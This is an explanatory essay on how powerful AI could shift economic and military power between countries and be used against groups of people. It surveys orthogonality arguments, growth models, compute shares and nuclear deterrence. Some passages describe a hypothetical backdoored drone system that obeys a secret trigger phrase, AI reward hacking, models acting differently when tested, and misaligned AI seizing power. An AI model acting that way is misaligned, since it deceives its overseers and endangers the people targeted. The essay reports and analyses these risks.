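# How powerful AI could shift global power and be turned against groups of people

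## What the risk is and the ideas it rests on

Artificial intelligence (AI) could change which countries, companies and people hold power, and how that power affects particular groups. The first risk can lead to the second. Whoever gets well ahead of everyone else in AI gains economic and military power, and AI systems then carry out much of what that power is used for. Any such system acts on some set of values, in the sense that it counts some outcomes for more than others. If those values mark a population as an enemy, or give its members no weight, that population faces a very strong actor with no reason to spare it. The population could be an ethnic or religious minority, a foreign nation, a caste, or the supporters of a banned party.

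Every link in the chain can fail. Rivals can copy, buy or steal a technology until the lead is gone, a process called technological diffusion. Courts, voters and other states can restrain a powerful actor. Many powerful actors also have no wish to hurt people for belonging to a group. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) warn in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that evidence for one step of a pathway to catastrophe does not automatically support the other steps. Their subject is extinction, but the same caution applies here. Proof that a chatbot is prejudiced is weak evidence that anyone will be able to act on that prejudice across a continent, and a forecast that one state will dominate does not show who, if anyone, would suffer under it.

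### What a lead in AI means

The term "transformative AI" describes AI by its effects. In *Some background on our views regarding advanced artificial intelligence* (2016), Karnofsky defined it for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy as AI that brings about a transition comparable to or bigger than the agricultural or industrial revolution. That is a very high bar, and his colleague Muehlhauser reported in *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"* (2019) that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it.

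Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is defined by ability, as AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as skilled humans. A system could be transformative without being general, since surveillance or autonomous weapons might reshape states by themselves. Authors also disagree about how capable AI must be to count as AGI. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, use the term only for AI that does every kind of intellectual work much better than humans, which others call superintelligence.

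Compute is the computing capacity that developers use to train and run AI systems. It matters because the field relies on deep learning, a family of methods that turns more data and compute into steadily better performance, as Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung explain in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026). Whoever owns more chips can train stronger models and run more copies of them. A lead might then widen, because AI helps engineers build better AI, which helps them build the next version faster. If this feedback were strong enough, the leader could gain what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to allow complete world domination.

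How far AI would shift global power is disputed. Sceptics cited by Rendall and colleagues argue that good ideas still have to get through procurement and production, that countermeasures could protect a rival's nuclear deterrent, and that spies could wipe out an advantage soon after it appears. Much of this doubt doesn't apply to the risk to groups of people, because a government can persecute a minority within its own borders without coming close to dominating the world.

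As of October 2026, nobody has demonstrated a decisive strategic advantage, but AI systems already do things that are relevant to one. In February, heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news account of the international scientific report of that name, reported the greatest progress in mathematics, programming, the natural sciences and autonomous operation, though the same systems could still fail at tasks as simple as counting objects. AI coding agents now play a crucial role in AI engineering, and Rendall and colleagues think that the loop in which AI speeds up its own development has arguably begun. They also see evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules meant to constrain them when this earns a reward, and they cite reports published in August by OpenAI and the AI testing organisation METR on a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.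 Forecasts of AGI vary widely. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts that gave a 50% chance of AI outperforming humans at nearly all tasks by 2047; many people now expect AGI within a decade, and a few think it has arrived.

### How a language model gets its aims

Most leading AI systems are built around a language model. The model starts as a huge set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which at first encode nothing. Developers train it by having it repeatedly guess the next word in an enormous amount of text. After each guess, the training program adjusts the numbers slightly to make the right word more likely next time. The model learns grammar, facts and ways of arguing through this process, and it can also learn the prejudices in the text.

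A model at this stage only continues text. Developers then refine it, and they increasingly use this post-training to improve its abilities, according to heise online. Fine-tuning means further training on a smaller set of examples, for instance a few thousand good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, people or other programs score them, and training makes the high-scoring kind more likely. Commercial language models go through a version that uses human feedback, as the philosopher Leonard Dung notes in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024). Some developers also write down principles and train the model to follow them. Finally, an operator gives the model standing instructions, called the system prompt, before any user writes to it.

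Value specification means everything that determines what a system aims at, from the training data to the system prompt. No single file holds a model's values. Training a leading model from scratch requires very expensive computing power, but fine-tuning an existing one requires far less, and writing a system prompt takes a few minutes. Many more people can therefore influence a model's values than can build one from scratch.

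Reinforcement learning rewards a system for what it does, but why the system does it remains largely unknown. Rendall and colleagues add that a wide variety of goals can produce the same behaviour. Two models might both treat all ethnic groups alike on an ordinary test, even though training gave one a general aim of fairness and the other treats groups alike only in the kinds of situation its training covered.

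### The orthogonality thesis

A natural hope is that a sufficiently intelligent system would see through hateful or absurd aims and drop them. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the standard argument against relying on this. His orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, where a final goal is something that an agent pursues for its own sake. Picture a graph with intelligence on one axis and goals on the other. Nearly every point on it is a possible agent. (The exceptions are cases like a mind too simple to hold a complicated goal, or a self-modifying mind that wants to be stupid and gets its wish.)

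Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends, and that skill can serve any end. His examples are an AI whose only aim is to count the grains of sand on Boracay and one that aims to make as many paperclips as possible, but an AI could also pursue the goal "keep this province free of that people". The thesis therefore allows for arbitrary values, meaning aims that reflect a controller's whim or an accident of training and that nobody has justified.

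Dung finds some support for the thesis in how developers train AI now. They can train a system to excel at collecting almost any reward they choose, even a silly one. Some game-playing systems have found exploits that let them score by moving in circles indefinitely instead of playing the game as intended. Dung leaves open whether the same holds for the broad, real-world ability that a superintelligence would need, since perhaps only some rewards can produce it.

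The orthogonality thesis is easy to overstate. Bostrom notes that a combination of intelligence and goals can be logically possible but still hard to build. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, fairly criticizes people for sliding from "an AI could have bad goals" to "an AI probably will". The thesis establishes only that competence by itself doesn't protect against bad goals. To judge how likely such goals are, one has to look at who builds a system and what they want from it, which Bostrom also suggests as one way to predict an AI's behavior. Rendall and colleagues expect states and leaders to demand AI that serves their interests rather than humanity's.

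The main philosophical objection comes from Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*. They think the usual argument that AI threatens human survival uses "intelligence" in two senses. An AI that escapes human control would need general intelligence, like that of humans but greater, whereas Bostrom's thesis concerns instrumental intelligence, the skill of reaching a given goal. Humans can ask whether their goals are good, and they sometimes change them as a result. Someone brought up to count sand could think it over and stop. A general superintelligence should be able to do at least as much, so the thesis looks doubtful for the systems people worry about.

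Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, agrees that such a system could reflect on its goals, but argues that it would judge them by the goals it already has. A paperclip maximiser deciding whether to change its goal would choose whichever option leads to more paperclips, which is nearly always keeping the goal. Häggström allows for odd exceptions, such as a stronger AI that threatens to destroy every paperclip unless the first one changes its goal. He also leaves unsettled the larger question of moral realism, the view that some things are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks about them.

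If moral realism is true, a superintelligence might discover moral facts much as it would discover mathematical ones. *Against Coercion* (2026) gives this a decent chance, and adds that a genuine moral agent would then follow those facts even against its designers' wishes. That would help anyone the designers meant to persecute. But a system might know what is right without caring about it. Philosophers called internalists deny this. On the strong version of their view, anyone who sincerely judges that an act is right has some motivation to do it. Dung cites a 2020 survey in which about 65% of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism and about 41% towards internalism, and he notes that realists are more likely than others to reject internalism. He argues that the danger remains even if internalism is true, because internalism is a claim about what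 counts as a sincere moral judgement. If a machine declares that killing is wrong and then kills, the strong internalist concludes only that its declaration was not sincere.

*The Specification Trap* (2025) makes a more practical objection that moral realism, even if true, does not tell a developer which moral facts are the correct ones. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that a complete separation of knowledge and values is unrealistic because, in living things, the two evolved together to serve survival and growth. That may be right, but Bostrom would expect an evolved social species to be loyal to its own group, so a link between knowledge and values gives outsiders little reassurance.

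On balance, the objection weakens the argument about extinction more than the one about harm to groups. Müller and Cannon grant that merely instrumental AI could cause very significant damage if people design or use it badly. Their evidence that general intelligences revise bad goals comes from humans, whose record is mixed. The officials who planned the Holocaust, several of whom had doctorates, could reflect on their aims but did not give them up.

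### Three routes to harm

A group can be harmed through carelessness, an open command from whoever is in control, or a hidden loyalty. Hypothetical cases show how these differ.

Suppose a relief ministry trains a system to distribute grain in a famine and rewards it for matching deliveries to recorded need. Nomadic herders rarely appear in the records, so the system sends them almost nothing, and thousands starve before an official works out why. Nobody meant to harm the herders, and officials have every reason to fix the error once they notice it. Careless harm of this kind is therefore easier to stop than the others, provided that someone is checking for it.

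Suppose a president has the interior ministry add a line to the system prompt of its policing AI, saying that members of a certain church are enemies of the state and telling it to find them and draw up arrest lists. The system does this promptly and accurately, so an engineer who checked it would find nothing broken. Only people with some power over the president could stop this.

A hidden loyalty, or secret loyalty, is a disposition to serve one person or group while appearing to serve others. Suppose an army buys a drone-control system that passes every test, but an engineer at the supplier has secretly trained it to obey one general whenever a certain phrase appears in its orders. On the day of a coup, the general sends the phrase, and the drones attack the districts of a rival ethnic group while the defence minister still believes he is in command. Rendall and colleagues report that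 leading AI systems can often tell when they are being tested and sometimes change their behaviour, so even better tests might miss a hidden loyalty.

### Obedient systems and uncontrolled ones

It also matters whether anyone still controls the AI system doing the harm. In the narrow technical sense, a system is *aligned* if it tries to do what its designers or users want. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that AGI poses a risk of catastrophe whether or not developers align it.

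If they fail, they have a very capable system with a goal nobody intended. Power and resources help with almost any goal, so the system has a reason to take them from humans and to stop humans from interfering. It could do this without hating anyone. Rendall and colleagues quote Stephen Hawking's comparison of such a system to an engineer who floods an anthill to build a hydroelectric dam.

If developers succeed in making an AI system obedient, it pursues the goals of whoever controls it, and those people may be malicious. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that catastrophic misuse needs a fairly well-aligned system, because a dictator cannot rely on machines that ignore his orders. Solving the technical problem of obedience therefore removes the danger of a system that defies its controllers, but leaves the danger of misuse in place or makes it worse. Sienicki and Sienicki also note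 that human misuse may begin with a system that works exactly as intended. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) separates the two dangers into "rogue AIs" and "malicious use", and lists competitive races and accidents inside organisations as further sources of risk.

For particular groups, an AI that obeys its operators is probably a more typical threat than one that escapes human control. An escaped AI that is indifferent to humans endangers everyone, including its former operators, while singling out one group usually takes a human who wants to. The two threats can overlap, since a system that a state has trained to treat a minority as a security threat might continue to do so after it escapes the state's control. A system can also obey one person while being outside another's control, as the drones in the coup do when they follow the general instead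 of the minister.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think developers need not choose between the two catastrophes, because AI could in principle be aligned in ways that don't raise the risk of misuse. But they think many current techniques plausibly do raise it. For example, a policing AI that refuses to draw up the arrest lists is less aligned with the president, in the narrow technical sense, than one that complies. A president who also controls the AI's training can try to train the refusal away.

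## How AI could widen the economic gap between countries

The harm a government could do to outsiders with obedient AI depends partly on the size of its economy relative to others, because that economy pays for its chips, factories and soldiers. If AI made all countries richer at the same pace, their relative sizes would stay the same. But growth might start to favour whichever economy is already largest, or machines might take over the cheap labour that poorer countries sell to the rest of the world.

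### Growth that favours the larger economy

Economies have grown roughly exponentially in recent history, which means by a similar percentage each year. Suppose one country produces eight times as much as another and both grow by 3% a year. After a century, each economy is about nineteen times its original size, and the first still produces eight times as much as the second.

The ratio changes if larger economies also grow at a higher percentage rate. The simplest way to write this is

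dY/dt = kY²

where Y is a country's output, t is time in years and k is a constant. Dividing both sides by Y gives a growth rate of kY, so an economy twice the size grows twice as fast in percentage terms. To get output at any date, put everything with Y on one side, dY/Y² = k dt, and integrate from year 0 to year t. The result is 1/Y₀ − 1/Y = kt, where Y₀ is the starting output, and therefore

Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t).

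This kind of growth is hyperbolic. With k = 0.01, a country with a starting output of 2 initially grows at 2% a year, and one with a starting output of 1 initially grows at 1%.

| Year | Larger country | Smaller country | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 25 | 4 | 1.33 | 3 |
| 40 | 10 | 1.67 | 6 |
| 49 | 100 | 1.96 | 51 |

The smaller country still grows, nearly doubling its output in 49 years. But the larger one doubles its output in 25 years, again in the next 12.5, and again in a little over 6, and by year 49 it has 98% of the combined total. In year 50 the formula would give it infinite output, which is impossible, so hyperbolic growth can last only until a shortage of land, energy or something else slows it.

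Ordinary economies don't behave like this, largely because they can't manufacture workers. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) explain in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* how AI could change that. If AI can do human jobs, an economy can spend its output on more AI workers, who produce more output to spend on still more. Some of them do research, and an invention can raise the productivity of every worker at once, so doubling all the inputs more than doubles the output.

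In their model, output equals AK^β, where K is the stock of machines and computers (including AI workers) and A is the level of technology. Ideas get harder to find as A rises. An estimate for the US economy implies that each 1% increase in research effort eventually raises productivity by only about 0.32%. Growth still accelerates if β + 0.32 is greater than 1, so β must be above 0.68. If doubling the machines at a fixed level of technology doubles output, β is 1 and the condition holds easily.

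However, these numbers imply an equation with Y raised to a power closer to 1.3 than 2. With a power of 1.3 and the same 2% starting growth for the larger country, the ratio takes about 112 years instead of 40 to reach 6. The gap still opens eventually, but only after much more growth.

Erdil and Besiroglu also calculate how fast an economy could grow without new inventions. From the price of computing and a rough estimate of how much computation a human brain does, they estimate that a machine that replaces one worker would cost about $15,000. An economy that saved a fifth of its income could then add these machines fast enough to grow by more than 30% a year, their threshold for "explosive" growth. The calculation relies on the strong assumption that the software is as efficient as the brain.

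### Could one country outgrow everyone else?

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay he calls speculative, Tom Davidson argues that if growth became faster than exponential after AGI arrived, an initial lead could keep widening until one country produced over 99% of the world's output. That country might gain a decisive strategic advantage this way without attacking anyone. For this to happen, output would eventually have to double every couple of years or faster. He thinks it could double in weeks at the limits of technology.

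Trade makes it harder for one country to outgrow the rest. Countries that trade freely grow more like one large economy than like several small ones, so trading blocs should be compared rather than individual countries. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it stopped trading while everyone had the same AI, other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest without trading with them. Davidson thinks the US could reach that share. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he estimates that a comparable gain relative to other countries would give the US about 70%. The US and its allies together already have more than half.

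No country makes everything it needs, though. Chipmaking relies on specialised firms in several countries, such as the Dutch company ASML, which builds the machines that print the finest circuits. Davidson argues that a leading country could accept a temporary loss, because when output doubles every year, a short period of slower growth matters little compared with dominance. If a sudden break in trade cut every country's output to a third, a country that had produced over half of the total would still do so afterwards. It could also reduce its trade ties gradually, or threaten to cut them to get better terms.

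This answer depends heavily on the losses being equal. A leader that lost its only source of advanced chips might suffer far more than its former partners, and might be unable to expand its AI workforce at all. But those partners would lose access to the best AI, and nobody knows which loss would be worse. A bloc that included the main chipmaking countries would run much less risk than the US alone.

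Davidson finds technological diffusion the most convincing objection. During the twentieth century, countries such as Japan and China grew much faster than the US by adopting existing technology instead of discovering it. A leading country that wanted to prevent this would have to stop spies and hackers, and keep foreigners from buying a robot and taking it apart. Foreign developers can even train their own AI on the answers of a model they rent.

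The leading country's companies would be a further obstacle, since they would want to sell abroad. AGI would give US firms abundant cognitive labour, but most of the world's factories and manual workers are elsewhere. Davidson imagines American AI systems instructing German workers on how to make robots in German factories. The US firms would earn a lot from such deals, and the robots would be in Germany. To stop the trade, the US government would have to make its companies poorer and push their customers towards Chinese suppliers.

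The size of the gap also depends a good deal on how much AI speeds up copying along with invention. If AI made the leader's engineers a hundred times faster, while foreign engineers took as long as they do now to work out how a machine was made, each copy would be obsolete by the time it was finished. But foreign engineers with nearly equal AI would work faster too, and they would have a finished machine to study. To keep up, they would need AI that isn't too far behind the leader's. A delay matters more when growth is faster. At 3% annual growth, an economy ten years behind the leader's is about three quarters as large as it would be without the delay. At 30%, it is about one fourteenth as large.

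Open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can run and retrain them, offer some evidence of how long it takes others to match a leading AI model. OpenAI announced o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model of the same kind, in January 2025. Davidson thinks the announcement of o1, with its graph of performance against computing time, was by itself enough to make such systems much easier to reproduce. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes another open model, OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, which came out about five months after xAI's Grok 4 and does about as well on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters.

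At today's growth rates, being four or five months behind the leading country would not be a concern. Even at 30% annual growth, a four-month delay would leave a country's output less than 10% below the leader's. If output doubled every month, the same delay would leave it with one-sixteenth of the leader's output.

These cases probably make diffusion look faster than it is. A small model can match a larger one on several tests and still be worse at long or unfamiliar work. The comparison also starts when the leader releases or announces a model, which may be well after the leader has it. Some models don't get a general release at all. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI's Economic Winners* describes how Anthropic, worried about cyberattacks, offered a preview of its Mythos model in April 2026 only to a group of organisations that would use it to improve their defences. And a country that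 downloads an open-weight model still needs the chips to run millions of copies.

The last objection Davidson considers is that people might refuse to join a bloc that aims to outgrow everyone else, because they could be the next to be left behind. If 51 of 100 people with equal shares of the economy form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. Davidson doubts that this would stop a determined group. Members might trust one another because they share an ideology, or they might use AI to make binding promises. A single country faces less of this risk, because its government can stop half of the economy from splitting off. People also stage coups even though doing so sets an example for later plotters.

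He tentatively concludes that the leading AI country, meaning the US or China, could probably outgrow the rest of the world if it made a large, coordinated effort to block diffusion. He doesn't know whether it would make that effort or whether the effort would work. He thinks the most likely case is a US-led bloc that tries to outgrow authoritarian countries by extending the current controls on chip exports. A small group that had seized power might also try to block diffusion. He deliberately leaves out the possibility that other countries would go to war to prevent the outcome, which seems a serious omission for a question about world domination.

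Expanding into space could make a temporary economic lead permanent. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the earth, so a country that captured the rest would control nearly all the energy in the solar system. If countries took shares of space in proportion to their economies, a country with 90% of world output at the time could keep that share. Without the expansion, it might reach the limits of technology and the others might catch up. If the first to arrive could take everything, a country with 60% of output might end up with nearly all of it. Davidson leaves open which of these outcomes is more likely.

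Davidson also considers whether a single company could gain a monopoly on the best AI and then more than half of the world's physical capital, which is worth about $400 trillion. He finds this surprisingly plausible but unlikely. If the company started with $1 trillion of self-replicating machines and a nine-month lead, the machines would need to double every month to reach $512 trillion. Davidson expected a doubling time of about a year soon after AGI, so he thought the company would probably fail. He later added that AI at that point would be more advanced than he had assumed, which improves the company's odds.

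### Countries that export cheap labour

Poorer countries could also fall behind without any race for dominance. Many of them rely on exporting goods that take a lot of cheap labour to make, such as textiles. *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2021) shows how automation could make such a country poorer in absolute terms even as the world gets richer.

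In one model, the world's output is K^α L^(1−α), where K is capital, L is labour and α is the share of income that goes to the owners of capital. The developing country has only labour to sell, so the wage is also its terms of trade, meaning the amount of imports it gets for each unit of exports. Automation raises α, which pushes the wage up by increasing total output and down by reducing labour's share of it.

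For example, suppose the world has 2 units of capital for each unit of labour, and automation raises α from 0.4 to 0.5. Output per unit of labour rises about 7%, from 1.32 to 1.41, so firms adopt the new method. But labour's share of output falls from 60% to 50%, so the wage drops about 11%, from 0.79 to 0.71, and the income of the country that sells labour falls by the same proportion. If its people were already close to subsistence, some of them might go hungry.

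This result doesn't always hold. If capital is abundant enough relative to labour (more than about 5.3 to 1 in this example's units), a small increase in automation raises the wage, because the extra output outweighs labour's smaller share of it. Higher returns on capital also encourage people to build more of it over time. Korinek and Stiglitz show that in a standard model where labour is the only input that people can't accumulate, workers end up better off in the long run. If another input, such as land, is also scarce, its owners may take the gains and workers may stay worse off.

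A government can tax people who gain from AI and compensate those who lose within its own country, but no government can do this across borders. Losing export income would also prevent poorer countries from becoming rich the way South Korea and other East Asian countries did. Those countries started by exporting cheap manufactured goods, then used the earnings and experience to make more complex products while learning from foreign technology. Knowledge of AI is harder to acquire than knowledge of earlier technologies was, because private companies own much of it.

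Foreign ownership of AI could widen the gap further. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) distinguishes a "Compute North" with its own advanced chips from a "Compute South" that must rent them. In the model in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026), income from foreign-owned AI leaves the country, and inequality among residents is the same whether foreigners or an autonomous AI system keeps the money.

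Poorer countries could still catch up by copying technology and building up capital, and Korinek and Stiglitz accept that these forces may dominate for some periods. Poorer countries often lack the engineers and managers who know how to put a new technology to use. Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, credit Korinek with the observation that AI might do this work itself and so speed up its own spread. Korinek and Stiglitz also think that China has changed enough to be among the winners, and they recall that economists have been badly wrong about development before, as when advisers told South Korea to concentrate on growing rice.

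### Who has the chips and who uses AI

If AI workers drive growth, the countries with the most chips have a head start. Stanford HAI estimates that the world's AI computing capacity is equivalent to 17.1 million H100s (an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit) and has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. MUFG's *Relative AI Computational Power* (2026), which draws on figures from the Federal Reserve and the research group Epoch AI, puts the US share of frontier AI compute at about 75%, China's at 15% and the European Union's at less than 5%.

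China's share is uncertain. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the computing power of the leading AI chips at the end of 2025, and that their share had fallen. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* gets about 11% from Epoch's data by counting gigawatts of electricity instead of computing power. The share is presumably higher by this measure because Chinese companies' chips do less work per watt. Epoch's estimates leave out smuggled chips. They also count chips by owner, not location, and a company may build its data centres abroad, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* points out. The US leads China by about five to one or by well over ten to one, depending on which figure is right.

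Most of this computing power belongs to a few firms. According to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world total in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. But the US lead has weaknesses. Stanford HAI notes that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, and the Council on Foreign Relations notes that Nvidia depends on China for critical minerals. China also generates twice as much electricity as the US.

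A country can profit from AI without building it. The Council on Foreign Relations cites Microsoft's estimate that 16.3% of people in the countries it studied used generative AI in the second half of 2025, up from 15.1% in the first half. The United Arab Emirates and Singapore ranked near the top, while the US ranked twenty-fourth. So the country with the strongest AI developers may not use AI most widely.

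Even so, richer countries use AI more on the whole. Appel and colleagues analysed one million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from August 2025. They divided each country's share of Claude use by its share of the world's working-age population, so a score of 1 means the two shares are equal. Israel scored 7, Singapore 4.6, Indonesia 0.36, India 0.27 and Nigeria 0.2. They warn that if heavy users gain most in productivity, AI could reverse the recent tendency of poorer countries to catch up. The figures are only a rough guide to economic effects, because they cover one company's customers and a conversation with a chatbot may contribute nothing to output.

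In *The Jagged Global Economy*, Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) estimated how much of the work done in 141 countries AI could take over or speed up. They took scores for each occupation, which other researchers had derived from 1,640 workers' judgements of 2,861 tasks, and averaged them for each country, weighting each occupation by the number of people in it. Luxembourg, with its large financial sector, scored highest at 0.37, and Burundi, with its subsistence farmers, scored lowest at 0.14. The share of office and professional workers explained 91% of the variation between countries. Such jobs make up 61% of employment in the US, 14% in India and 5% in Mozambique.

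The exposure scores also predict AI use. A score 0.10 higher is associated with about twelve times as much use of Claude per person. But exposure can mean higher productivity or lost jobs, and the scores don't distinguish between the two. They also leave out harm from abroad. Tajikistan's own exposure is below average, but Russia's is high, and money sent home by migrants there makes up 37% of Tajikistan's economy.

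These results make the poorest countries the least exposed because they mainly measure how much of a country's own work AI could do. They largely miss the threat to cheap labour from automation elsewhere. A garment factory in a low-wage country may have few tasks that a chatbot could do, but it can lose its customers when a richer country automates its own factories. That harm comes through export prices and depends on robots that can do physical work cheaply. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) mentions the same danger for services that companies now outsource abroad. It also cites an estimate that AI could add more than twice as much to growth in advanced economies as in low-income ones.

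### The case for slower growth

Most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth significantly, as Davidson acknowledges. The Council on Foreign Relations cites a 2024 estimate by MIT economist Daron Acemoglu that AI would add no more than 0.66% over ten years to total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital. Anthropic extrapolated that existing models would add 1.8 percentage points to annual US labour productivity growth, which is much higher but still far from explosive. Irwin and colleagues report that the estimates in a 2026 White House review of AI's effect on global output ranged from 1% to 45%.

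AI's visible effects so far support the cautious view. Growiec and colleagues, who take transformative AI seriously, call the economic impact disappointing outside narrow uses such as coding. They blame slow adoption and the need to reorganise work, which can lower productivity at first. In a late 2025 European Central Bank survey of more than five thousand firms, 27% weren't using AI and only 7% were using it significantly.

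Bottlenecks are a more fundamental reason for doubt. If every product needs some work that only humans can do, that work eventually limits total output, however cheap everything else becomes. For example, if humans must still do a fifth of the work on each product, each worker could produce only five times as much as before, even if machines did the rest instantly and for free. Land, energy and regulation could also hold growth back.

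Erdil and Besiroglu reply that people who raise these objections rarely work out how much growth a bottleneck would still allow. Growth that stopped after a tenfold increase in output would still be enough to upset the balance between countries. They also think regulation could prevent such growth only with lasting global cooperation, because every country would be tempted to defect. Still, they put the odds of explosive growth by the end of the century at about even, and warn against confidence in that figure because it relies on applying economic models far beyond the conditions in which they have been tested.

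Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe AI as a "normal technology", which people will adopt gradually, much as they did electricity. Growiec and colleagues trace the disagreement to whether AI remains a tool that needs human workers or becomes able to replace them in every essential task. Today's systems are mostly still tools, while the hyperbolic argument depends on nearly full replacement, including in physical work. The argument is a forecast about machines that don't exist yet, so current figures on chips and chatbot use can't confirm or refute it.

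AI could widen the gap even if it turns out to be a normal technology. If it raised annual growth from 2% to 3% in rich countries and didn't change growth elsewhere, rich economies would be about a third larger after thirty years than they would have been without it. But poorer countries would have those thirty years to adopt the same tools.

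## How a military lead could lead to war or careless development

A rich country can pay for a stronger army, but AI could also change the military balance directly, before it has much effect on the size of economies. This is dangerous even if no country ever dominates the rest, because a country that expects to fall far behind might start a war while it still has a chance of winning, and developers who are afraid of losing the race might skip safety work to finish first.

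### What AI could do for an army

Faster science may matter more than drones or any other particular weapon. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, uses submarines as its main example. The US, Britain, France and Russia keep nuclear missiles at sea, where an enemy can't easily find them, so anyone who struck first would still face retaliation. If AI made research on underwater sensing ten times faster by 2030, the following decade would bring a century of progress at the old rate. The US plans to build twelve Columbia-class submarines, and before the last of them first went on patrol, the science would already be fifty years beyond the level expected when that submarine retires.

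Superconducting sensors are very good at detecting the small disturbance that a submarine's metal hull makes in the earth's magnetic field, but they have to be kept extremely cold. AI shows some promise in the search for materials that superconduct at higher temperatures, which would make it more practical to spread such sensors across an ocean. Nobody has confirmed a breakthrough. Pruet and colleagues offer the tenfold speed-up as an illustration and note that very few measurements exist of how much AI speeds up science.

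AI could also help with planning. A troop movement might look good for the first five steps and turn out to be a trap at the eighth. If one side's AI can reliably check ten steps ahead and the other's only six, the first side can set traps that the second can't see. A modest improvement in AI could therefore have a sudden effect on the battlefield if it lets the AI look far enough ahead to detect a typical trap.

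The effects are already visible in cyber operations. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, reports that the company's Mythos Preview model can find weaknesses in software and combine them into an attack without human help. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* raises the possibility that a superintelligence could break through any cyber defence and disable an enemy's command systems. But defenders can use the same tools. The makers of the Firefox browser used Mythos to fix more security bugs in one month than they had in all of 2025.

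AI could also make secrets harder to keep. Pruet and colleagues separate secrets about people, such as what a cabinet said about its war plans, from secrets about the physical world, such as a trick in weapon design. An AI might guess the first kind from patterns in how officials behave and work out the second kind from physics, without any spying. Yet it might do this work in a small data centre that no foreign observer would notice. Governments could then lose their old secrets while knowing less about one another's newest weapons.

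Anthropic expects a government to put a new AI capability into military use within weeks. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who writes ChinAI, a newsletter on Chinese AI, disagrees in *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. He found that electricity took decades to transform armed forces, mostly through communications, transport and logistics. He also points out that the "weeks" estimate comes from a discussion of the war in Ukraine, and that people have exaggerated AI's role in drones there. Ding's history is good evidence about technology that needs new equipment and habits, such as a network of ocean sensors, but weaker evidence about cyberattacks, because an army can run better hacking software on computers it already owns.

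### Whether nuclear weapons would still deter

The political scientist James Fearon doubts that any of this would let one nuclear power conquer another. In his chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), he argues that AI would have to provide either a nearly perfect defence or a first strike that left the enemy nothing to retaliate with. Such a strike would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stockpiles at about the same time. It would rely on thousands of pieces of equipment that nobody could test together beforehand.

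A hypothetical example shows how hard it is to destroy all of a country's nuclear forces in a first strike. Suppose the defender has 50 submarines, launchers and other targets, and the attacker has a 98% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all 50 is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. Even at 99.9% per target, the attacker would have about a one in twenty chance of missing at least one, and could then lose cities to retaliation.

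The defender can also make the attacker's job harder, often without advanced AI. It can add decoys and disconnect its command systems from outside networks. If the attacker's missile defences improve, the defender can deliver its weapons some other way. Russia, apparently worried about American missile defence, is developing Poseidon, a long-range nuclear-powered torpedo. Fearon suggests that a desperate state could smuggle small nuclear devices into its enemy's cities, much as criminals smuggle drugs.

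Fearon thinks economic size matters little in a conflict between nuclear powers. North Korea has about 7% of the US population and a tiny economy, but its weapons make an invasion extremely dangerous. He compares such a conflict to an auction, in which the side that cares more can win by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A conventional war is more like wrestling, where strength usually decides the outcome.

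Fearon's argument makes conquest of a nuclear power look unlikely, even in the submarine example. An enemy that could detect submarines underwater would still have to destroy all of them, as well as every weapon on land. But countermeasures take time to build, and rapid scientific progress might leave a country vulnerable until they were ready. Fearon accepts that some countermeasures are also frightening. He has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail the people who control the weapons.

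Rendall and colleagues object that he seems to discount superintelligence because it is hard to imagine, though a threat can be hard to imagine and still be real. That is a fair criticism of one passage, but several of the limits he describes would apply to any intelligence. For example, no computer can predict a general's route if the general picks it by tossing a coin in private.

Most countries have no nuclear weapons, though, so Fearon's argument gives them no reassurance.

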